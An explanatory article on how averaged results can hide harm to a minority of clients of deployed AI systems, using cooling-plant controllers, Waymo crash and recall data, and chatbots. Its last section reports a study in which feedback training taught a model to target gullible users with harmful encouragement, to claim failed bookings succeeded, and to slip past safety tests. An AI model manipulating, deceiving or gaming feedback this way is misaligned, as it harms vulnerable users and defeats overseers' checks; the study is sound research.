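# AI systems that serve varied users and sites: why a good average can hide harm to a minority

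## Clients, tasks and what an average leaves out

Developers often deploy one AI system to many different clients. A firm may sell the same controller to many cooling plants, run one chatbot for all its users, or use one driving program on every kind of road. A *client* here is any single case the system has to serve, such as a plant, a user, a hospital or a set of driving conditions. Developers usually train and judge such a system by its average result over all clients, but that average can be good while a small share of clients get bad results, even every time. Researchers have proposed ways to measure how that share fares and to train systems that serve it better, though often with somewhat worse results for the majority.

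*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) groups the examples of cooling, chatbots and driving together. It describes variation between "environments, tasks or clients" as a major challenge to using reinforcement learning, the training method behind all three, outside the laboratory.

### Three systems and their clients

The cooling example comes from real trials described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). DeepMind, Google and the building-systems firm Trane ran a learned controller on two chiller plants, which make cold water for the air conditioning in large buildings. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the controller read about 50 sensor values and chose 12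 settings. Its score was the negative of the plant's energy use. It used about 9% less energy than Trane's rule-based controller on the campus and about 13% less at the complex.

Both sites used the same learning algorithm, but each had its own configuration, with daily retraining on the accumulated data. This was closer to reusing a method at each plant than to shipping one finished controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout. That seems right, and two plants are far too few to reveal a problem that affects one site in ten.

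Chatbots come closer to the pure case, because every user gets the same policy. Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, put a learned dialogue manager into Google Assistant for conversations about animals. It chose among sentences that other programs proposed, and was trained on crowd workers' ratings of each sentence. In a live experiment with real users, it beat the earlier model on conversation length, on how often users went along with the bot's questions, and on explicit positive feedback. Some users could still have had a worse time than before, since average conversation length can rise even if some users' conversations get shorter.

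The driving example is only an illustration. It shows a grid of driving conditions, sorted by weather and traffic density, and compares two imaginary driving policies. One has the higher average over the grid, but the other does better in the risky corner. Greenberg and colleagues think a car should drive safely on any road, even if that makes it more cautious than necessary on some.

### Returns, values and the average objective

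In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward. It learns a *policy*, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines as a mapping from situations to actions, or to probabilities over actions.

The *return* is the total reward from one run, such as one conversation, one drive or one day of cooling. The textbook version discounts later rewards:

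$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Practitioners adjust this freely. Luo and colleagues dropped the discount $\gamma$ and looked a fixed time ahead instead, partly because facility managers find that easier to understand.

Papers on reinforcement learning use the word *task* for the problem that one client poses. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that tasks in this literature usually share the same possible situations and actions but differ in what earns reward, in how the world responds to an action, or in where a run begins. For example, two chatbot users may want different replies to the same sentence. A car may have the same goal on two roads, to arrive without hitting anything, but respond differently to the brakes on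 each.

The same policy on the same client still gives a different return each time. The *client value* is therefore the average return that one client gets over many runs, which for client $i$ is

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{client } i]$$

The *average objective* is to find the policy with the highest mean of $V_i$ over all clients. It involves two averages, an inner one over each client's good and bad days and an outer one over clients.

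*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats choosing a policy by its expected reward as an instance of the old principle of maximum expected utility. The principle fits the inner average rather well, because one party faces uncertain outcomes and its gains on some days can make up for its losses on others. It fits the outer average less well, because the gains go to one party and the losses to another.

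Meta-learning trains a system to adapt to a new task from a little experience. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that practises in many kitchens so that it can quickly find the pots and spices in a new one.

Adapting to each client can narrow the gaps between clients. But the standard objective for meta-learning in reinforcement learning is still a mean over tasks, which can hide a kitchen where the robot adapts poorly as easily as before. One version of the objective also leaves the first few runs with a new client out of the score so that the system can explore. Beck and colleagues point out that this permits more risk-taking. That is fine in a simulator but less acceptable in a client's kitchen.

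### Ten clients, two policies

In a hypothetical system with ten clients, policy A gives nine of them a value of 10 and the tenth a value of −20. Policy B gives all ten a value of 6. Zero is what a client would have had without the system, so the tenth client under A would have been better off not signing up.

The mean is (9 × 10 − 20) / 10 = 7 under A and 6 under B, so maximizing the average means choosing A.

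How bad could things get for the tenth client before the average changed sides? Its value would have to fall below −30, where the two means are equal. This limit depends on how small the minority is. If a share $p$ of clients gets $x$ and all the others get 10, policy A ties with policy B at

$$x = 10 - \frac{4}{p}$$

With one client in ten this gives −30, and with one in a hundred it gives −390. The rarer the badly served client, the more harm it can suffer before that harm outweighs, in the average, the same modest gain to everyone else. A larger minority affects the average more. With two clients in ten at −20, the mean under A drops to 4, which is lower than the mean under policy B.

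Other common summaries also hide the harm to the tenth client. The median client gets 10 under A, and A would win a vote among the clients by nine to one. Averaging over runs instead of clients can hide the harm further. If the tenth client, being poorly served, uses the system a third as often as each of the others, the mean over runs under A rises to about 8.9, although no client is better off.

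A can still be the right choice in some settings. If one landlord owned all ten plants and paid all ten energy bills, the landlord should choose A and accept the worse result at the tenth plant. Even with ten separate owners, the nine who do better under A gain 36 in total over policy B while the tenth loses 26, so in principle the nine could compensate the tenth and still come out ahead. In most deployments, nobody arranges that payment, and each client gets only its own result. In the slides for their conference talk, Greenberg and colleagues give two reasons why the expectation may not suffice, "single test task" and sensitivity to risk.

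The example also assumes that the ten values share a scale, which real returns often don't. In the cooling trials, every return is negative because a plant always uses some energy, and a large plant uses more than a small one however well the controller runs it. A mean of raw returns would mostly reflect the largest plants. Luo and colleagues report savings relative to the previous controller, which avoids this problem and makes zero mean no change.

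### A badly served client and a bad day

The example assumes that the tenth client gets −20 on every run. Without that assumption, the overall figures can be exactly the same even if no minority of clients does worse than the rest. For instance, policy C could give every client −20 on a random one in ten runs and 10 on the others.

| Policy | What clients get | Mean over all runs | Lowest client value |
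|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine clients always get 10, one always gets −20 | 7 | −20 |
| B | Every client always gets 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | Every client gets 10, except for a random one run in ten at −20 | 7 | 7 |

An engineer who pools the runs without noting which client each came from can't tell A from C. In both, 90% of runs score 10 and 10% score −20. The variance is 81 in both as well. What differs is where that variance comes from, and a standard identity splits it:

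$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(V_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid i)\right]$$

The first term on the right is the variation between clients, and the second is the chance variation within each client. All 81 comes from the first term under A and from the second under C.

Only variation between clients leaves anyone persistently worse off, because other variation averages out over time. With one independent run a day, a client under C has less than one chance in ten thousand of averaging below zero over a month. Under A, the tenth client averages −20 whether over a month or a year. If clients care only about their long-run average, C is better than B for every client. The same pooled record could therefore justify replacing the system with B if the system is actually A, or keeping it if it is actually C.

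Energy use at real plants varies a lot by chance. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between their controller and Trane's, because weather and occupancy greatly change a building's energy use whichever controller is running. One day of high energy use at one plant is therefore very weak evidence that the controller is a poor fit for that plant.

This mistake has a longer history in medicine. Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, imagines a headache trial in which 60% of patients on paracetamol are free of pain after two hours. The result would be the same whether the drug worked for 60% of people every time or for everybody 60% of the time. He also describes a real trial in which 71 patients each took two different doses of one drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, and 14 only to the higher one. The other eight responded only to the lower dose, which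 makes little sense if responding is a fixed trait of a patient. Senn attributes this to patients' responses varying from one occasion to the next.

A cut-off makes the error easier to make. In asthma trials that count a 15% improvement in breathing as a response, a patient at 14% is a "non-responder" and one at 16% is a "responder". Senn (2014) points out in *Responder despondency* that on a second measurement "they could easily change places". Labelling the lowest-scoring tenth of chatbot users after one conversation each carries the same risk.

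The remedy is to observe the same client more than once. *Response heterogeneity*, a paper on personalised medicine in psychiatry and chronic pain, recommends trials in which each participant receives both the treatment and the placebo repeatedly, but acknowledges that such trials are rare because they tend to be too long, too expensive or unethical. Repeated observation is easier for operators of deployed software, since a chiller plant produces a reading every five minutes and regular users come back.

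The split depends on what counts as a client. In driving, if a client is a set of conditions, then heavy rain in dense traffic can be a client that the system consistently serves badly. But no car owner drives only in those conditions, so an owner's own average may still be fine. Someone whose daily commute runs through the worst conditions all winter is much closer to the position of the tenth client. Anyone who claims that a system fails in "10% of cases" needs to specify whether that means 10% of people or 10% of everyone's journeys.

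Chance variation between a client's runs can also do serious harm. Good drives don't make up for a fatal crash, even if the client's average value is 7. Research on risk-averse reinforcement learning deals with the worst runs of a single task, while Greenberg and colleagues focus on the clients who do worst on average. They propose to maximise the mean value among this worst-off share of clients (its *conditional value at risk*) instead of the mean over everyone. Because they average each client's runs first, one terrible run doesn't by itself put a client in that group.

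Greenberg and colleagues' commercial argument also depends on persistence. If 10% of clients report poor performance, they write, potential clients may hold back from adopting the technology even though its average return is high. In the ten-client example, an eleventh client deciding whether to buy would hear nine good reports and one dreadful one under policy A. Under policy C, after a month of use, it would hear ten reports of an average near 7, with some complaints about bad days. Greenberg and colleagues offer the argument as motivation and cite no study of whether real buyers behave this way.

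## Cooling plants and roads: how physical conditions create a badly served minority

A client gets bad results month after month only if it differs from the other clients in some lasting way. In cooling and driving, these differences are mostly physical. A plant has its own machines and climate, and a commuter drives a particular road at a particular hour. A system also gets little practice in rare conditions, because most of its experience comes from common ones.

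### How one plant differs from another

A big cooling plant has several chillers, the refrigeration machines that cool its water, along with pumps and cooling towers that release the heat outdoors. One of the main decisions is how many chillers to run, and the best number depends on the plant. Luo and colleagues plotted data from hours with similar outdoor conditions and found that two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kW), but less at 800 tons. At a plant with larger machines, the load above which two chillers use less energy than one would be higher, so a controller that had learned this threshold at a plant with smaller machines would switch on the second chiller too early.

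Climate affects how a plant must cool as well as how much. Some plants have a "free cooling" mode, in which cold outdoor air cools the water and the chillers' compressors stay off. This mode has its own settings and limits, and someone has to decide when to switch to it. A plant in a hot climate may never use it, while a northern plant may depend on it for months.

Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Control of District Cooling Energy Plant with Reinforcement Learning and MPC*, simulated a plant with a cold-water storage tank, which lets it run its chillers when electricity is cheap. Every heat exchanger in such a plant has a maximum capacity, and which one reaches its limit first depends on the cooling load, the weather and the controller's choices. A hotter site may therefore have a different bottleneck. Guo and colleagues gave their controller the weather and the electricity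 price as inputs, because otherwise it would probably work well only in the conditions it was trained on.

Buildings also differ in how steady their cooling demand is. Luo and colleagues started from an algorithm that Google had used in its data centres, where demand hardly changes. Demand in a commercial building varies with its occupants, and they had to add a lot of specialist knowledge to make the method work there.

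Even a single plant changes over time. Mineral scale, dirt, corrosion and bacterial films build up on the heat exchangers over months or years and make a chiller less efficient, until someone cleans it and the efficiency jumps back. Temperature sensors drift, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. At one site, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The AI controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F in the main pipe, the warmest the rules allowed. At a plant with accurate sensors, the same setting would send out water 2°F too warm.

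Some of the differences come from people. The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings, and some of these used values the facility manager had picked. Managers had never had to write their rules down so exactly. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. In other cases they ruled out actions the old rule-based controller took every day. Luo and colleagues found these problems by comparing the two controllers' decisions, then worked through them with Trane. Without that work, a plant with ordinary machinery could get poor savings because of how its staff had set the limits.

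### The trials on two plants

The trials that produced the savings of about 9% and 13% ran for three months at each site, in seasons when the weather was changing between warm and cool. The learned controller and Trane's alternated daily, and the team discarded the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's result. They sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers only within the same band, and averaged the differences, weighting each band by the time the plant had spent in it.

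This design handles the weather well, but the result may not hold at other sites or times, because the weights of the bands come from that site during those three months. Savings were larger in cool weather at low load and smaller in hot weather at high load. Luo and colleagues suggest that on a hot, busy day the equipment runs close to its maximum, which leaves the controller few choices. On a mild day it can, for example, run the cooling towers harder so that the chillers can work less.

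A made-up example shows what this could mean for other clients. Suppose a controller saves 15% in cool hours and 3% in hot ones. Averaged over all hours, a site with 80% cool hours would save 12.6% and a site with 10% cool hours would save 4.2%, even though the controller works equally well at both in the same weather. The percentage saved on the bill could be lower than these averages because sites use the most energy in hot hours. If a site spends half its time in each kind of weather and uses twice as much energy when it's hot, the average saving over its hours is 9%, but its bill falls by only 7%.

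In the real trials, the learned controller still beat the rule-based one by a small margin in hot weather at high load, and it broke the limits on sensor readings about as often. Neither site resembles the tenth client from the earlier example, who would have been better off without the system. A hot-climate plant could be worse off with the system if its small savings didn't cover the cost of installation, or if the controller made mistakes on days with no spare capacity to correct them. There was no sign of either in the trials.

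They may also understate the benefit to a typical plant. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers at both sites while preparing for the trials, so the learned controller was compared with better controllers than most buildings have. Its advantage grew during the trial, but Luo and colleagues can't separate the possible causes, which include more data, software fixes and the arrival of autumn.

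A more important qualification is that fitting the system to each site took a lot of work. Each plant's configuration listed its sensors, possible actions, objective and limits, and engineers chose the controller's 50 or so inputs from 176 available measurements. Each daily retraining added only about 300 data points, yet the facility manager expected the controller to match the old one within a few weeks.

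The plant's old records were of limited use because the rule-based controller hardly ever varied many of its settings. A model trained on those records learned to predict energy use without taking the controller's actions into account, which made it useless for decisions even though it predicted well. The team fixed this by choosing the inputs by hand, testing the model against relationships that cooling experts knew to be true, and training only on data from the learned controller, although they had about ten times as much from the old one.

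Skilled engineers had therefore dealt with much of the variation between plants before it could affect the results. Luo and colleagues say that large-scale use would require much less engineering at each new site. They suggest simulating many kinds of facility and transferring what a controller learns in those simulations. If a company cut the engineering, unusual plants would presumably lose the most, because the standard configuration would fit them worst.

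### What newer building trials report for each site

Ideally, an operator would publish the savings at every building that runs the same controller, measured in the same way. Field research has mostly produced results for single buildings or parts of them. Luo and colleagues list three notable earlier field tests, which covered one office room, one floor of an office building, and the hot-water systems of 20 houses. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, cites a survey by Wang and Hong which found that only 11% of reinforcement learning studies had been carried out in a real building. Wang and Hong named limited generalisation as one of three obstacles to adoption.

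Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested two controllers in a home with a heat pump. Reinforcement learning saved 20.9% compared with a constant thermostat setting, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 38.3%. Model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the building, saved 18.1%, with an interval from 4.4% to 30.9%. These are good results, but the intervals are so wide that a similar trial could easily fail to distinguish this home from one with a true saving of 5%.

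Savings can also vary a lot within one building. The same review describes a simulated office where a trained controller saved between 5% and 12% of heating energy across four scenarios with different weather, occupancy and temperature requirements.

One response is to stop expecting a controller to transfer between buildings. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a deployed system for chilled-water valves that keeps learning from each building's own data, on a device in the building. It also estimates how the building would have done without it, which is the comparison each client needs. The paper cites a 2023 statement by researchers in the field that lists the cost of modelling each building and the lack of any standard evaluation among ten open questions. The lack of a standard evaluation makes a badly served minority harder to find, because buildings can't be ranked by their savings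 if one saving is measured against a constant thermostat and another against a well-tuned rule-based controller.

There are good physical reasons to expect some cooling plants to do much worse than others, and some evidence of large variation within single buildings. A count of plants that did badly would be much stronger evidence, but these trials are too few and too small to provide one.

### How a dangerous 2% of miles disappears into a fleet average

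Driving has far more data than cooling, but it has a problem that cooling mostly lacks. Crashes are rare, and the people in danger may only ever encounter the system under one set of conditions.

Suppose 2% of a fleet's miles carry ten times the usual crash rate. Relative to the usual rate, the fleet's average is

$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 10 = 1.18$$

The average is only 18% higher, but a person who travels only on those miles faces ten times the usual risk, and someone who does half their travelling there faces 5.5 times. In general, if a share $p$ of miles carries $k$ times the usual rate, the average is $1 + p(k-1)$ times the usual rate. The result depends on whose miles are counted, because $p$ is 0.02 for the fleet but 1 for a commuter who travels only on the riskier miles.

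An operator might not notice the 18% increase. If it expected 100 crashes a year, it would now expect 118, and chance alone moves a count of 100 up or down by about 10 in a typical year. The problem is easier to see from the conditions in which the crashes happen, since 20 of the 118, or 17%, would fall on 2% of the miles. But the operator would need to record the conditions for all its miles, including those without crashes.

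Comparing a driverless fleet's average crash rate with that of human drivers can also hide worse performance on a minority of roads. A fleet could crash 85% less often than people do on 98% of its miles and 50% more often on the other 2%. If people crash at the same rate on both kinds of road, the fleet's overall crash rate would still be about 82% lower than theirs.

In this last example, driverless cars do worse on the rare miles than human drivers would, whereas in the first they may only do worse than on their other miles. Icy roads are more dangerous for everybody, and a driverless car that crashes more on ice than on dry tarmac may still be the best available way to travel on ice. Whether the passenger is badly served depends mainly on how the car compares with a human driver in the same place.

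### Crash records by city

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with serious injuries, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It publishes these results by city.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent US research body funded by insurers, has also analysed an earlier period. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police.

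| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference (Waymo, to June 2026) | Difference in police-reportable crashes (IIHS, 2021–2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower | 4% higher |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower | not included |

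No city does badly in Waymo's own figures. The percentage reductions differ mostly because the human benchmarks differ. Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Atlanta has the second-largest percentage reduction but also the second-highest rate of injury crashes, so which cities rank as worst served depends on which of the two measures is used.

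Austin has the worst result of any city in the IIHS analysis and the lowest injury rate in Waymo's. The two can both be right, because they count different kinds of crash over different years. IIHS also had only 64 driverless crashes to divide among four cities, and Waymo only began limited service in Austin in 2024, so a handful of crashes could produce the 4% figure. These results are not enough to conclude that Austin was badly served or that IIHS was wrong about the early months.

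Both comparisons control for location. Waymo uses human crashes from the counties where it operates, counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road it uses, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also corrects for unreported injury crashes. IIHS compared the same places and years, and its researchers removed duplicate reports, incidents that happened with the automation switched off or off public roads, and events that weren't really crashes. They then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police, and kept about 22% of 736.

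Neither analysis shows how the cars perform in rare conditions. Waymo acknowledges that crash rates are generally higher late at night and that it can't adjust for this, because the human mileage data come as annual averages. Its current cities have hardly any snow. The IIHS comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate during those years, according to the trade publication Auto Service World. A fleet could perform badly at a certain hour of the day in all of these cities and still produce the results in the table above.

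### Crash types

Waymo also divides its crashes into 11 types. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the human benchmark, and two involving only one vehicle, compared with a predicted 72. Its weakest result among the injury crashes is for rear-end collisions, where it had 88, 48% fewer than the predicted 169. Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the crashes in the benchmark.

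In most of these crashes, somebody else probably drove into the Waymo car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crash reports from all US operators of automated driving systems (ADS). Jang estimated that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were the striking vehicle 0.12 times for each time they were struck, compared with 1 for human drivers. Jang notes that a habit of braking abruptly could make automated cars easier to hit, though the data show no sign of it. Passengers may be injured whoever is at fault. Someone who travels mainly in stop-and-go traffic may get a smaller safety benefit than the 82% figure, although the published data don't measure this directly.

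Jang mainly asked what share of crashes were of each type. Answering this doesn't require mileage data, so the analysis can include companies that don't publish any. Among driverless-car crashes in 2021–2024, the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human drivers' crashes. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. The ranges reflect different definitions of which crashes are serious enough to count.

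The finding on turning is the weaker of the two. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' written accounts, and its classifications matched the coded federal data on crash type in about 74% of cases. The difference in turning disappeared when Jang checked it with a broad count that didn't use the language model and adjusted the data on human drivers to match the places where automated cars drive.

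A method like this can't show that any type of crash is rare in absolute terms. If a system halved all its crashes except one type, that type's share would rise even though its rate hadn't changed. Crash type also describes how the vehicles collided, not the driving conditions. A passenger choosing whether to travel at dusk in the rain wants to know the risk of any crash in those conditions.

### Dawn, dusk and turning

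*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) comes closest to examining the effect of conditions, though it is now rather old. It compared 2,100 accidents of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 accidents of human-driven vehicles, matching accidents that had happened in similar circumstances. Vehicles with automated driving systems generally had lower odds of an accident, with two exceptions. According to Jang's summary, accidents were 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent when turning.

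There are reasons to be careful with the figure of 5.25, although it seems to reflect the kind of minority condition that an average would hide. The data cover only accidents, so they don't show how many miles vehicles drove at dusk without one. If test fleets did an unusually large share of their driving at dawn and dusk, they would have an unusually large share of their accidents then too, even with no extra risk per mile. Matching crashes by their circumstances makes the two sets more alike, but it can't make up for the missing mileage data. The data also mix fully automated vehicles with cars that have driver assistance, where a person is still supposed to be in charge. And the rules for reporting a minor bump were much stricter for automated vehicles than for ordinary drivers.

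The result for turning seems to conflict with Jang's, since Jang found relatively few crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path. Jang points out that the two studies address different questions about different vehicles, and does not try to reconcile the results. The dawn and dusk result is best treated as a reason to collect mileage by time of day. It may have been a real weakness of the systems on the road in those years, but it is weak evidence about those operating in 2026.

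### Stopped school buses

Regulators have paid more attention to how Waymo's cars behave around stopped school buses than to any crash statistic. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is showing flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

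The school district in Austin counted 19 such incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. Topka, who directs the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall.

Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traces the fault to a software release of 20 August that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. After the release, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it had finished installing a fix by 17 November.

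*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the incidents had continued, with 23 recorded in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January. Waymo's chief safety officer replied that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week. The schools and Waymo could both be right. Even 2,000 encounters a week would come to about 40,000 over 20 weeks of school, so the 32 recorded violations would be fewer than one per thousand encounters. This estimate favors Waymo, because it compares violations in two cities with encounters across the whole country.

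One of the January incidents had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a clear, dry morning in Austin when a Waymo car with nobody in it was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers are not a high standard for comparison here.

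On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened a further inquiry, this time into whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March.

This case differs from the exposure example because nobody was hit in the incidents behind the recall, so they add nothing to the crash rates above. In a safety comparison based on crashes, the fleet's behaviour around school buses would look perfect until one of its cars injured a child. The risk also falls on children who are not Waymo's passengers. They board a bus on a street that the cars use, perhaps every school day, and cannot opt out of the service.

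A software fault also recurs more consistently than human carelessness. Some human drivers always stop for school buses and others often don't, but every car with the August release had the same weakness. According to Waymo's recall report, 100% of the affected vehicles had the defect. A child who encountered many of these cars would therefore have been exposed to it many times.

Two more recalls in 2026 concern conditions that make up few of the miles driven. According to NHTSA, software in one recall could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road, and cars in the other could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive while it worked on permanent fixes. Its published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so the 82% figure does not reflect the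 freeway fault.

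## Chatbots: harm concentrated in a small share of users

A chatbot's clients are its users, who differ in how they write, what they already know, what they ask about and how they react to a reply. A small share of them can be badly served in two different ways. The system may be less able to help them, for instance because they write in a language or dialect that it handles poorly. Or, if developers train it on users' reactions, it may learn to give harmful replies to the people who give such replies a thumbs-up.

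Users who get poor answers will often rate them poorly, which gives the developer some warning. But users who get harmful replies that they like will look in the ratings like some of the most satisfied users.

### Worse answers for less fluent and less educated users

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested how three leading language models' answers changed with the user's background, using two sets of questions about factual accuracy and truthfulness. The models disproportionately gave inaccurate answers, untruthful answers and refusals to users with weaker English, users with less education and users from outside the United States.

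Factual questions suit this kind of test because they have known answers, so the researchers didn't need to rely on users' opinions of the replies. Users usually don't know the answer to the question they ask, and they never see what the chatbot would have told someone else, so a person who gets a slightly worse answer every time may rate the system as highly as everyone else does.

The models in that test are several generations old. Average accuracy has risen since then, but the gap may not have closed. Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 95% for fluent users and from 70% to 80% for less fluent ones. Both groups are better off, but the less fluent users go from getting 1.5 times as many wrong answers as the fluent users to getting four times as many. A developer would have to test each group separately to notice this. If a group does lag behind, one proposed remedy is training that gives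 more weight to minority preferences.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

The clearest demonstration that feedback can teach a model to harm a minority of users is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), though the models it tested were small even then and are now old. Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. They call a user *gameable* if a system can get positive feedback from that user by harmful means.

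In each round of training, the model replied to a batch of users, and a second language model, playing the users, rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then started the next round with the updated model. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits this data because it doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message.

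At first, every simulated user was gameable. In a therapy-like setting, users described a temptation, such as gambling, drinking, theft or violence, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. Within a few rounds, a model that had almost always behaved properly was encouraging users to give in. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell, and the model praised the plan.

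Harmful behaviour emerged in the three other settings too. The model learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, since the user couldn't see the error. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and to agree with political opinions however extreme they were.

Not every user in a therapy-like conversation would realistically reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users gameable. Each conversation came with a short profile of the user, similar to the notes a chatbot's memory feature keeps. The profiles of gameable users hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the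 rest appropriate advice.

The model could also learn to target users from hints unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to treat people who liked red harmfully and people who liked blue properly. It learned this faster than it had with the gullibility traits, perhaps because being told that someone was gullible had made it more careful at first.

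### Why harming a few users raises the average

Made-up ratings illustrate why training pushes in this direction. Suppose ordinary users rate sound advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while gameable users rate sound advice 4 and harmful encouragement 9. If 2% of users are gameable, three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Rating from ordinary users | Rating from gameable users | Mean rating |
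|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 8 | 4 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

A model that can tell the two kinds of user apart gets the highest mean rating by treating them differently. Compared with giving everyone sound advice, this raises the mean by the share of gameable users times the extra rating each of them gives, here 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. The gain shrinks as gameable users get rarer but never turns negative, because ordinary users' ratings stay the same.

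In the earlier example of ten clients, policy A had the higher average because nine clients gained at the expense of the tenth. Here nobody gains, and only the harmed users' own ratings improve. A developer who trained for the worst-off users as measured by ratings would do no better. The lowest rating in the table is 4 under sound advice for everyone and 8 under the targeted policy, so the targeted policy leads by an even wider margin on the worst-case objective than on the average. Giving the minority more weight protects these users only if the developer measures how they fare by something other than their approval.

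Even a gain of 0.1 in the mean can affect training, because the selection step magnifies it. The thumbs-up examples are the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, or 6.25%. If gameable users gave the highest ratings whenever the model encouraged them, 2% of users could supply nearly a third of those examples.

The model does need good evidence that a user is gameable. With the ratings above, encouragement has the higher expected rating only if the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. A weak hint is enough when half of all users are gameable, but when only 2% are, the hint has to be about 59 times as common among gameable users as among the others. The profiles in the 2% experiment were written to contain strong hints, and real users may give weaker ones.

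Williams and colleagues also gave both kinds of user identical opening profiles and messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. The researchers expect these figures to depend on how common gameable users are, which fits the calculation above. If gameable users were rare, a model this unsure about who was gameable would get more reward by giving everyone sound advice.

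### What the safety tests and remedies missed

The researchers ran the trained models on two public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. Even some of the models trained entirely on gameable users showed little change.

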